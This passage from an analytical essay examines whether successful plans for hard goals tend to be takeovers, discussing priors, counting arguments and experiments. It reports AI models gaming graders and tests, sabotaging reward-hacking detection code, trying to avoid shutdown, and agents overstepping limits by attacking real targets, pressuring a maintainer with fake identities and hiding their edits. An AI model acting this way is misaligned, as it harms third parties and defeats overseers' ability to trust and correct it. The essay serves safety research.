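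The figures would look different if power couldn't remove the obstacle. If the battery needed eleven months of testing no matter what resources anyone had, and nearly every plan failed for chemical reasons, all five kinds of plan would succeed at about the same low rate. Enrichment would then be close to 1 even though the goal was very hard. Bensinger treats difficulty as a reason to gather resources, but some tasks are hard because nobody has had the right idea, and a plan that contains the idea may need only a small laboratory.

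Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives several other reasons why extra power might stop helping. A player who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. Short deadlines can also work against large seizures of power, which take time, and the 10 percent success rate for seizure within one year may be far too high. Some products also have little room for improvement. More steel won't make a fork twice as good if it is already 95 percent as good as a fork can be.

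Large projects also depend on other people's cooperation. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists alive. Most of what anyone can do comes from access to a society's accumulated knowledge, tools and trade. An entity somewhat smarter than a person can buy a larger share of these, but can't easily replace them. A battery plan that involves seizing the mines may lose the suppliers and engineers it relies on, so continuing to pay them might work better.

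The best answer to Grace is that the drawbacks of a seizure depend on who carries it out. People who try to take over a country's mines usually fail, so such plans are bad ones for people. A system that could run and defend the mines without human help would lose much less by alienating everyone. Gallow warns against assuming that drawbacks shrink as intelligence grows, since a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what a superintelligence wants. That warning is fair about desires, but the chance that a seizure succeeds is a fact about the world, and it could well rise with ability. The same written plan can therefore be likely to fail for a company and likely to succeed for a superhuman system, so success rates from human history don't settle what enrichment would be for such a system.

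The kind of goal also matters. A plan to open one factory can be completed, and owning more mines adds nothing after that. Grace notes that competitive tasks are different, because each improvement is worth having as long as an opponent keeps improving too. If the company's score is its lead over every other battery maker, with no upper limit, a plan can raise it by building better batteries or by ruining competitors. Once its batteries are about as good as they can be, ruining competitors may be the only way left to score higher.

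## How the answer depends on where the plans are drawn from

In the battery example, seizure made up 0.01 percent of the model's plans and less than 1 percent of its one-year successes. If seizure had made up half of the plans, with the same success rates, it would have accounted for about 98.5 percent of the successes. The two cases differ only in the source of the plans, since the chemistry, the mines and the police are the same in both.

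"Most successful plans are dangerous" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how probable each plan was before checking whether it works. Counting plans doesn't help, because adding a pointless step to a plan makes a new one, so there are infinitely many of every kind. Turner makes this point against Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, and argues that choosing a probability distribution over plans already assumes something about how an AI system comes up with them. A system that is averse to lying and a system that hates people would settle on different plans for the same goal.

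The debate involves four distributions of plans: all plans that can be written down, weighted by length; plans weighted by simplicity; the plans a trained agent makes; and the plans a model trained on human data would produce.

### Every writable plan, weighted by length

Bensinger's MIRI essay weights plans by their length in some existing formal language. The usual rule halves the weight for every extra bit.

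The result depends on the language. Suppose one language has a built-in command for "apply for a permit" that takes 10 bits, and another needs 40 bits to describe the same step. A plan that includes the step has about a billion times as much weight in the first language. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who debated MIRI's essay in its comments, asked why any existing formal language should describe what training a neural network does, or describe it better than it describes human learning.

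Bensinger's conclusion could hold even if the language is badly chosen. A handicap of 30 bits is fixed, so if the advantage of takeover plans keeps growing as goals get harder, it eventually exceeds the handicap. But that might happen only for goals far harder than any a developer wants to achieve.

As another commenter complained, nobody is building a machine that draws plans this way, because it would be hopelessly inefficient. Bensinger uses the distribution as a stand-in for the systems he expects machine learning to produce. He expects them to resemble randomly sampled plans, in the ways that matter, more than they resemble the plans of a civilization of von Neumanns. How good the stand-in is depends on how the real systems get their plans.

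### Plans weighted by simplicity

A short program can produce a long plan. A plan to seize every mine in a country might run to thousands of pages, but a short program could produce it by searching through possible actions and printing whichever sequence yields the most metal. Weighting plans by simplicity, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces them, can therefore give takeover plans much more probability than weighting them by their own length.

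A commenter on the MIRI essay doubts that lethal plans would dominate a distribution that favors simplicity. The commenter guesses that Bensinger's claim rests on the idea that if a lethal plan is very likely to succeed, most minor variations of it succeed too, so lethal plans are overrepresented among the successes. The commenter objects that this isn't enough if lethal plans are also more complex, since a fully worked-out plan to take over the world may need much more detail than a modest plan for the same goal.

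For example, if a takeover plan takes 20 more bits to specify than a modest plan, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. If the takeover always succeeds and modest plans succeed once in 1,000 attempts, only about one success in 1,000 is a takeover. Takeovers would be the majority of successes only if modest plans succeeded less than about once in a million attempts.

The objection shows that lethal plans needn't dominate, but it doesn't show that they are more complex. If a short program can produce the takeover, as with the mines, its simplicity makes it more likely to be drawn, even before we consider whether it would succeed.

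The same reader suspects that the argument for danger depends on assuming that an AI system would maximize its chance of success. A system might instead take the first plan that seems good enough. Its choice would then depend on its inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning system prefer some solutions to others that fit its training equally well.

Drawing a successful plan at random gives very different results from choosing the plan most likely to succeed. Suppose one plan in a million is a takeover, and takeovers succeed 99 percent of the time while modest plans succeed 90 percent of the time. Among successful plans, about 1.1 in a million are takeovers. A system that chooses the plan with the highest chance of success returns a takeover every time. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top 1 percent of plans, ranked by chance of success, returns a takeover about once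 in 10,000 draws.

Turner contends that people who locate the danger "in the task itself" implicitly assume a planner that picks the plan most likely to succeed. That isn't quite fair to Bensinger, whose thought experiment draws at random among the plans that work. But Turner's more general point, that such arguments assume something about how a system chooses, does apply to Bensinger, since he assumes that plans are drawn by length and the failures thrown away.

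### Counting arguments

When nobody knows the right distribution, people sometimes treat all possibilities as equally likely and count them. The best-known argument of this kind concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument, as set out in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, is that nearly any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, so there are "more" possible schemers. Carlsmith finds a hazier version more compelling, in which the claim is only that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer and that the possibility deserves real weight.

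Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer both versions with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They take a neural network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers on only 992 worked examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Of the assignments that fit the 992 examples, the share that gets even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A counting argument therefore implies that the network should memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but it learned to add.

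Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same problem produced a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, even though many of these bad networks were close to it.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that equally unknown possibilities should get equal probabilities. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a 50 percent chance if the only two possibilities are that it happens or it doesn't. They don't think appealing to simplicity fixes this. If a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, calling a hypothesis simple is only another way of calling it likely.

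Their parody is very effective against counting input-output tables, but some other count might still work. A commenter on MIRI's essay points to evidence that ordinary training produces much the same networks as repeatedly drawing all of a network's weights at random until a draw fits the data. If that is right, counting settings of the weights instead of tables of sums would have led to the correct prediction that the network learns to add. Counting is informative when the things counted are the things the process samples. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument that working proteins are too small a share of all possible proteins to have arisen by chance. That argument fails because evolution doesn't assemble each protein from scratch at random.

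A later LessWrong post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The question has no answer until we know how the line is drawn. If the person picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If they pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

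One critic replied that under almost any description of an AI system's possible goals, only a tiny share are friendly, unless somebody builds friendliness into the description. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example from biology. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce legs. Yet the animals that evolved tend to have legs, because legs are useful to them.

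The critic and the author disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10^9999, then supposed that training on human data might raise it to about 20 percent and further training to perhaps 50 percent. The critic said these numbers were made up and accepted that nearly all of the work is finding out how training changes the odds. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train real systems.

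Both were arguing about the goals of future minds, which nobody can sample today. A prior learned from human data can be sampled. A developer who wants to know how often a model proposes takeovers doesn't have to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, because the model can write a million plans and somebody can check them. But a million plans give little evidence about an event with a probability of one in 100 million, and even less about whether such a plan would work.

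### Choosing a maker of plans

Training produces a system that makes plans, which Turner describes as a plan-generating function, rather than picking plans one at a time. Two such functions can return different plans in the same world, with the same safe and dangerous options. An honest system with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would probably work and keep looking for a safe one.

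This also affects the arithmetic, because all of one system's plans share a source. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a system that answers every hard request with a takeover plan, and the other 999 produce systems that never do. Averaged over runs, one plan in 1,000 is a takeover plan. But a developer who trains one system and asks it for a million plans gets either no takeover plans or a million. Requiring a higher score doesn't change which kind of system the developer has. Reading ten of its plans would show which kind it is, unless the system behaves differently when somebody is checking.

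A commenter on Turner's post thought that the space of plans could still explain a great deal, and offered a comparison with two equal containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. In principle, somebody could flick the door open and shut so quickly and precisely that well over half of the particles end up on one side. In practice, anyone who closes the door will find the particles evenly split, and "there are hardly any uneven arrangements" is a perfectly good explanation. Similarly, perhaps most programs that would create a device for uploading minds would also kill everyone, and perhaps that is a good first explanation of why a real attempt would go badly. The commenter took no firm position on whether the comparison holds, but thought that refuting it takes more than pointing out that other distributions are possible.

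Turner disagreed in part, and the post itself allows for a weaker conjecture that optimizing hard for success tends to produce systems that choose dangerous plans, because so many successful plans are dangerous. This is plausible because training rewards a system when its plans succeed, so which plans succeed helps shape the system. But training can only respond to the plans that the system tries. A training exercise in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world, may contain no power grid to seize, but it often contains a flawed test that the system can cheat.

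### How far a human prior's protection extends

In the following illustration, every plan is either ordinary or a takeover. Ordinary plans achieve a certain goal once in 100,000 attempts, and takeovers achieve it once in 10.

| Source of plans | Takeovers among all plans | Ordinary plans that succeed | Takeovers that succeed | Takeovers among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 99.99% |
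| Human prior | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| Human prior, harder goal | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Human prior, goal equally harder for both | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 0.01% |

With equal weights, nearly every success is a takeover, as Bensinger would expect. Under the human prior, only one success in 10,000 is a takeover, even though the success rates are the same. With the harder goal in the third row, half of the successes under that prior are takeovers, although takeovers are still one plan in 100 million.

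When takeovers are rare in the prior, the calculation is:

odds of a takeover among successes = h × (success rate of takeovers / success rate of ordinary plans)

Here h is the prior probability of a takeover. The prior offers protection as long as the ratio of success rates is well below 1/h, which is 100 million. The ratio is 10,000 for the first goal, which meets this condition, and exactly 100 million for the harder goal in the third row, which does not.

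The protection therefore depends on which success rate falls faster as goals get harder. In the third row, the success rate of ordinary plans fell by a factor of 100,000 and that of takeover plans by a factor of only 10, so takeovers make up a larger share of the successes. In the fourth row, both rates fell by a factor of 100,000, and takeovers are as rare among the successes as before. If the takeover rate fell faster, perhaps because people resist more fiercely when more is at stake, takeovers would become rarer among the successes as goals got harder.

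With a lower h, takeovers make up half of the successes only at harder goals. Suppose the pattern of the third row continues, with the takeover rate falling by a factor of 10 each time the ordinary rate falls by a factor of 100,000. If the prior probability of a takeover were one in 10 billion instead of one in 100 million, takeovers would reach half of the successes only when ordinary plans succeeded about once in three trillion attempts. Making takeovers 100 times rarer therefore moves that point to goals at which ordinary plans succeed about 300 times less often.

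These goals are very hard for this model. In the third row, finding one plan that works would take about five billion draws on average. A more capable model's ordinary plans might succeed at the same goal often enough to bring the ratio back down, but that model might also be much better at takeovers.

Belrose and Pope doubt that searching harder through humanlike plans would find any plans for a takeover. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for a number of surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier, trained on past lawsuits, rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the chosen plan to be something like an instruction to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Blackmailing the hospital into canceling all surgery would also prevent lawsuits, but it wouldn't get the best rating, because the classifier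 responds to simple features of old plans, such as mentions of cleaning and checking.

Their expectation of an exploit is reasonable if a plan is scored only on its text. But if the score measures what happened after somebody carried out the plan, a takeover that worked gets full marks.

### Whether the plans stay human when the task is superhuman

In the illustration, h stayed at one in 100 million as the goal got harder, which is a strong assumption. People have written many plans for opening shops but none that produced a whole-brain emulation, so a model has to extrapolate to plan for that goal.

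Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives reasons to expect a humanlike extrapolation in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks the usual argument for power-seeking wrongly assumes that an AI system pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model needn't derive its methods from the goal alone. If this is right, a model asked for a superhuman battery plan would produce what some humanlike character would write with superhuman skill, and most such characters wouldn't plan a coup.

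Amodei still sees ways such models could be dangerous. Their training data includes plenty of science fiction in which AI systems rebel, and a model might take on that role. It might also take an ordinary moral idea to a monstrous extreme. Or training might happen to select a character that seeks power.

Nearly three years earlier, Bensinger had argued in the MIRI essay that training on human data doesn't produce something human. He compared a model of people to a model of the weather, which can predict clouds well without being a cloud. He wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever become capable enough to build a whole-brain emulation. If they could, he thought, most ways of being that good at imitation would involve a complex and alien optimization process, which might be good at many other things too.

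A commenter on the MIRI essay replied that developers with a good predictor of people would ask it how a person would achieve a goal, and follow that plan, rather than ask it to achieve the goal. The plans that a model expects people to use are a very different set from all the plans that would work, and Bensinger would have to show that plans in the smaller set are dangerous too. This is a good answer for any task that people can do, but if nobody can do the task, an accurate prediction of what a person would write is a plan that fails. Somebody who wants a plan that works then has to select for success, so the ratio of success rates matters again.

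Much of the remaining disagreement is about inductive biases. In the same discussion, a commenter called dxu asked whether it isn't enough that a network's biases differ from ours, since an arbitrary set of biases is unlikely to produce the plans that people would. Pope answered that people's biases also differ. He gave the example of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, who have quite unusual brains but don't develop strange, alien values. He added that training on human data gives networks somewhat humanlike biases. Overall, he saw a small or moderate advantage for the view that the two kinds of learner converge, and thought the implications for safety were murky.

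Another participant went further, arguing that language models and the language areas of the brain learn from much the same data and form much the same internal representations. An opponent replied that this argument would prove too much, because an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data with the same objective and not think like a person at all. The first participant conceded that even a thoroughly humanlike system wouldn't be safe by default, because people aren't reliably on each other's side either. That concession matters more for the anchoring argument.

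The anchoring argument depends on takeover plans staying improbable, not on the model thinking like a person. Even a very alien system could meet that condition wherever it has enough examples of what people do. Where it has none, what it writes depends on its inner workings, and the argument about ideal imitators in new situations shows that good predictions in the past guarantee little. Inheriting a human character wouldn't bring h to zero either, since some people do plan coups.

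### When cheating spreads to other behavior

If a model contains a mixture of humanlike characters, training that rewards one bad habit could strengthen the characters that have it, along with their other behaviors. Direct evidence of this comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through exploits.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious people in tests, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting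 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues found something similar with much milder cheating. They trained models on about a thousand examples of gaming the grader on small tasks such as writing a poem. Although the examples were harmless, GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

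Such a spread could undo the protection of a human prior. Suppose that a model writes as a cheat 0.1 percent of the time and as an honest character otherwise. The cheat exploits a flawed test half of the time, and the honest character does so 1 percent of the time. The cheat proposes a takeover once in 100,000 plans and the honest character never does, so h starts at one in 100 million. Now suppose that training shifts the model toward the character more likely to exploit three tests in a row. Each exploit multiplies the odds of the cheat by 50, so three of them raise its probability from 0.1 percent to about 99 percent, and h rises to about one in 100,000. Even though nobody selected for takeovers and the easier goal in the table got no harder, the share of successful plans for that goal that are takeovers rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 11.

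One remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested fits this explanation well. When they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other bad behavior mostly didn't follow. A permitted exploit isn't evidence of bad character, so it would hardly change the odds in the calculation. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations worked less well, because the model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent.

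The experiments support Amodei's picture of inherited characters, but they also show why it is only partly reassuring. The researchers supplied the cheats or the examples of cheating, so the results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. No one measured workable takeover plans, either. But a low h measured before reinforcement learning may not describe the model afterward, even if the worst behavior the training rewards is cheating on a test.

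## What experiments show about useful and harmful outputs under selection

Researchers have measured how often models produce exploits and other misconduct (h) and how often they produce correct answers (u). A recent study of exploits comes close to measuring enrichment, but nobody has measured it for takeover plans.

### Which exploit a model learns first

When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge, which compares the answer with a reference solution. The model in training earns a reward if the judge accepts its answer. Some judges wrongly accept a lone "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first.

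Their prediction uses a pattern's exposure, which is the rate at which the model produces the pattern before reinforcement learning, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. This product is h × P(high score given dangerous), the numerator of Bayes' rule for exploits. If a pattern makes up 4 percent of answers and the judge wrongly accepts it 60 percent of the time, its exposure is 2.4 percent, or about six rewarded answers in a training step of 256.

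Lyu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and problems with whole-number answers. Because the model hardly ever wrote any of the 14 exploit patterns on its own, they first planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with exploits so that each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. Then they trained it for 300 steps against one of seven judges, with no KL penalty. The main experiment had 36 runs, including three with no planted patterns.

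An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, and in each of those 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that exploit in six of the 12 runs, and ranking them by the model's production rate alone would have identified it in two.

A follow-up planted only two patterns, "{" and "Thought process:". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86 percent of the time and "{" 69 percent of the time, but the model wrote "{" several times as often, and "{" took hold first in both runs. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced it. Lyu and colleagues explain that once one exploit fills most of the answers, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can score above the average. The model's initial tendency to write a pattern therefore matters most early in training, and the judge's acceptance rate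 matters more later. A developer who stops early mostly has to worry about exploits that the model already produces fairly often.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its weaknesses. A judge with 97.9 percent accuracy accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while one with 93.3 percent accuracy accepted it on 13 percent. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run.

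### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the model solved once or twice in eight attempts. They took hold in none of the 12 runs with easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each problem. It then makes each answer more or less likely according to its "advantage", which is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by the spread of the rewards. An answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group and has a large effect on the model. In these experiments, the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large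 on hard problems as on easy ones.

Enrichment explains the same result. An exploit's enrichment is the rate at which the judge accepts it divided by the rate at which the judge accepts answers in general. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of all answers to hard problems and about 64 percent of all answers to easy ones. A "{" that fools the judge 63 percent of the time therefore has an enrichment of about 3 on hard problems and about 1 on easy ones, where it works no better than trying to solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an exploit becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's starting answers, meaning its enrichment is above 1. One pattern they predicted would become common never did, because its enrichment was only about 1.15. The judge accepted it 30 percent of the time and the starting answers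 26 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that enrichment grows as u falls, at least for exploits. But it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one kind of mathematics and patterns that the researchers planted, in the main runs by replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without planting, the model produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all of these, the model would be rewarded for an exploit only about once every 36 steps. The planted exploits that took hold were first rewarded between 234 and 804 times, and at the natural rate 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps. The three runs with no planted patterns showed no exploitation. A low h did protect this model for 300 steps, although a larger model might find exploits that aren't among the 14.

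### The starting rate doesn't fix the timing

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report in *SimHack* that a low h doesn't always mean a long delay. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs with 33 training recipes. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but didn't show the function's code. The model could get the full reward by writing its own version that accepted any solution. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit this loophole.

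A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes reached onset later than one that hardly hacked. With the same starting model, onset also varied with the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the learning rate, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under recipes that were not used in the fitting. Its average error was 11.3 percent, while estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 percent.

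These results conflict less with the exposure study than they seem to. The starting rate of hacking is only one of the two factors in exposure, and Lyu and colleagues also found that it predicted little by itself. They compared exploits within a run, which all share a training recipe, while Deng and colleagues compared recipes. Still, two models with the same measured h can differ greatly in how much they hack after the same number of steps, so it isn't enough for a developer to measure h before training.

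Correct answers matter in both studies. Hacking began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. They used the simulator to choose four problem orders that delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent on average, compared with four standard orders, and slightly improved honest performance before onset.

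Some runs had a different loophole, which let the model earn full reward by passing only the few example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most answers that did this were faulty programs, and far fewer simply listed the expected outputs. The lists eventually dominated, perhaps because a list of the right outputs passes the example tests every time, while a faulty program passes them only by luck.

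### How rare correct answers are

The inseparability claim assumes that useful outputs are so rare that selection has to move a long way to reach them. For problems with known answers, researchers can estimate u with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, its pass@256 is about 92 percent.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises an influential 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models scored higher when each had hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, only 0 to 1 percent of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model. Yang also cites work that reproduced much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without rewarding correct answers.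 One method samples from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, in which likely answers become even more likely. If this works, correct answers to these problems are mostly outside the low-probability tail.

Yang compared 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they had started from. Each model made eight attempts at physics and mathematics problems. When the starting model often reached the length limit before finishing an answer, most of the change in score came from how often the trained model finished. When the starting model had enough room, the gain came mostly from the trained model being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained model's score, after subtracting problems that only the starting model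 solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, only about five (3.5 percent) held up when Yang took more samples or read the answers.

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time will fail eight times in a row about 43 percent of the time, so the starting models probably already had some of the apparently new abilities and failed to show them in eight attempts by chance. This makes the small gains stronger evidence for Yang's conclusion. But the starting models had already learned from the written reasoning of other models, so they weren't trained only on human data.

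*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception in writing formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 85.7 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model did better with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

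Even this doesn't prove that the solutions were absent from the starting model. If that model fails in all 256 attempts, u is probably below about 1.2 percent, but it could still be one in 1,000. The sampler also left out the least likely tokens at each step and favored the more likely ones, so some solutions could have been more common in the model's full distribution than in the samples. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which longer training expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak.

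These results count against the inseparability claim for ordinary technical problems. If u is 10 percent, selection needs to multiply the probability of a correct answer only about tenfold to make it reliable. If selection is capped at a tenfold increase, an exploit with an h of one in a million would rise to at most one in 100,000. The exposure study allows a rough estimate of h/u from a model's natural behavior. Its model solved about 16.6 percent of the hard problems and wrote one of the known exploits about once in 9,200 answers, so h/u was about one in 1,500.

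However, the benchmarks consist of problems with known answers. A plan that would outdo every human expert could have a u far below one in 1,024, and none of these experiments took enough samples to test this. The experiments also don't measure side effects, since a mathematics answer is either right or wrong and doesn't hurt anyone.

### Misconduct in games

Open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to succeed by behaving badly. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to measure this. In its text-based stories, an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions, some ethical and some not, and earns rewards for reaching goals. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning and no ethical restraints were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 and similar models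 also showed a sharp trade-off between ethics and success.

This apparent high enrichment comes from comparing different agents, not the outputs of one agent. An agent trained hard for reward could lie more often both when it succeeds and when it fails, and its lies would then have an enrichment of about 1. The people who wrote the stories also decided which actions were rewarded, so a trade-off in a drama full of intrigue may not apply to building a battery factory. The conflict experiments with agents that protected their assigned goals did compare outputs of the same agent, and the enrichment was only about 1.3 in the environment with the clearest figures.

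In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities for misconduct in a newer set of games, which allows a cleaner count of it. Agents played games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a mock file system. Depending on the game, the files contained the solution, the opponent's instructions or a bug in the game's code, or let the agent insert text into what the opponent read. Software flagged each use of these opportunities. The table shows how often agents used each one at least once in three consecutive games, averaged over 12 models.

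| What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Exploited a bug in the game | 34.8% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Read the hidden solution | 12.7% |
| Inserted text into what the opponent read | 3.8% |

These figures estimate h. They don't show whether the misconduct helped the agent win, and the software counted opening the solution file out of curiosity as cheating. Manipulating another player, the closest of the four behaviors to taking power, had the lowest rate. Seven of the 12 models never did it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did it 31.4 percent of the time. Gemini accounts for over two-thirds of the total, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model's behavior.

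Roth and colleagues also changed the difficulty of three games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the game got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in every model but didn't eliminate it. When one set of agents played ten games in a row with a continuous memory, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

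In these games, h rose as the goals got harder. This matters for the anchoring argument, which is easiest to defend if h stays constant. An agent that can't solve a puzzle honestly looks for something else to try, so both u and h change in the unfavorable direction.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out serious misconduct in leading models from six developers. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they do it. Anthropic also describes a case outside the laboratory, in which the maintainer of a widely used charting library rejected an AI agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

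### Agents that attacked real targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out what the models could do, it left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

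In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the attempt was, in a small way, a plan to take power, because malicious code in a widely used project can give an attacker access to many people's computers, and the owners may not notice for a long time.

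AISI attributes the attacks mainly to the agents' persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. If none existed, every successful output would break the rules, and no cap on selection could separate success from misconduct. But AISI adds that some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge within the rules.

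Anthropic's report on an earlier incident contains a purer example. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its exercise impossible, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It tried to quit eight times, but the test environment gave it no way to. It then found a machine that belonged to an unrelated organisation, broke in and collected passwords. The model seems to have mistaken this machine for part of the exercise.

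In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July attack, based partly on replaying it from a saved point. AISI rewrote the summary of events that Mythos 5 received to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). The model agreed that an attack would be harmful, then went ahead, and often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. In Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026).

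All of these figures are estimates of h for a trained agent, and they differ enormously depending on the situations that a researcher counts.

| Situations counted | How often misconduct occurred |
|---|---|
| Replays of Mythos 5 from just before the attack | 83% |
| Mythos 5's runs of the AISI challenge | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's runs of the same challenge | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Transcripts that Anthropic searched for similar attacks | 4 incidents in 481 million |

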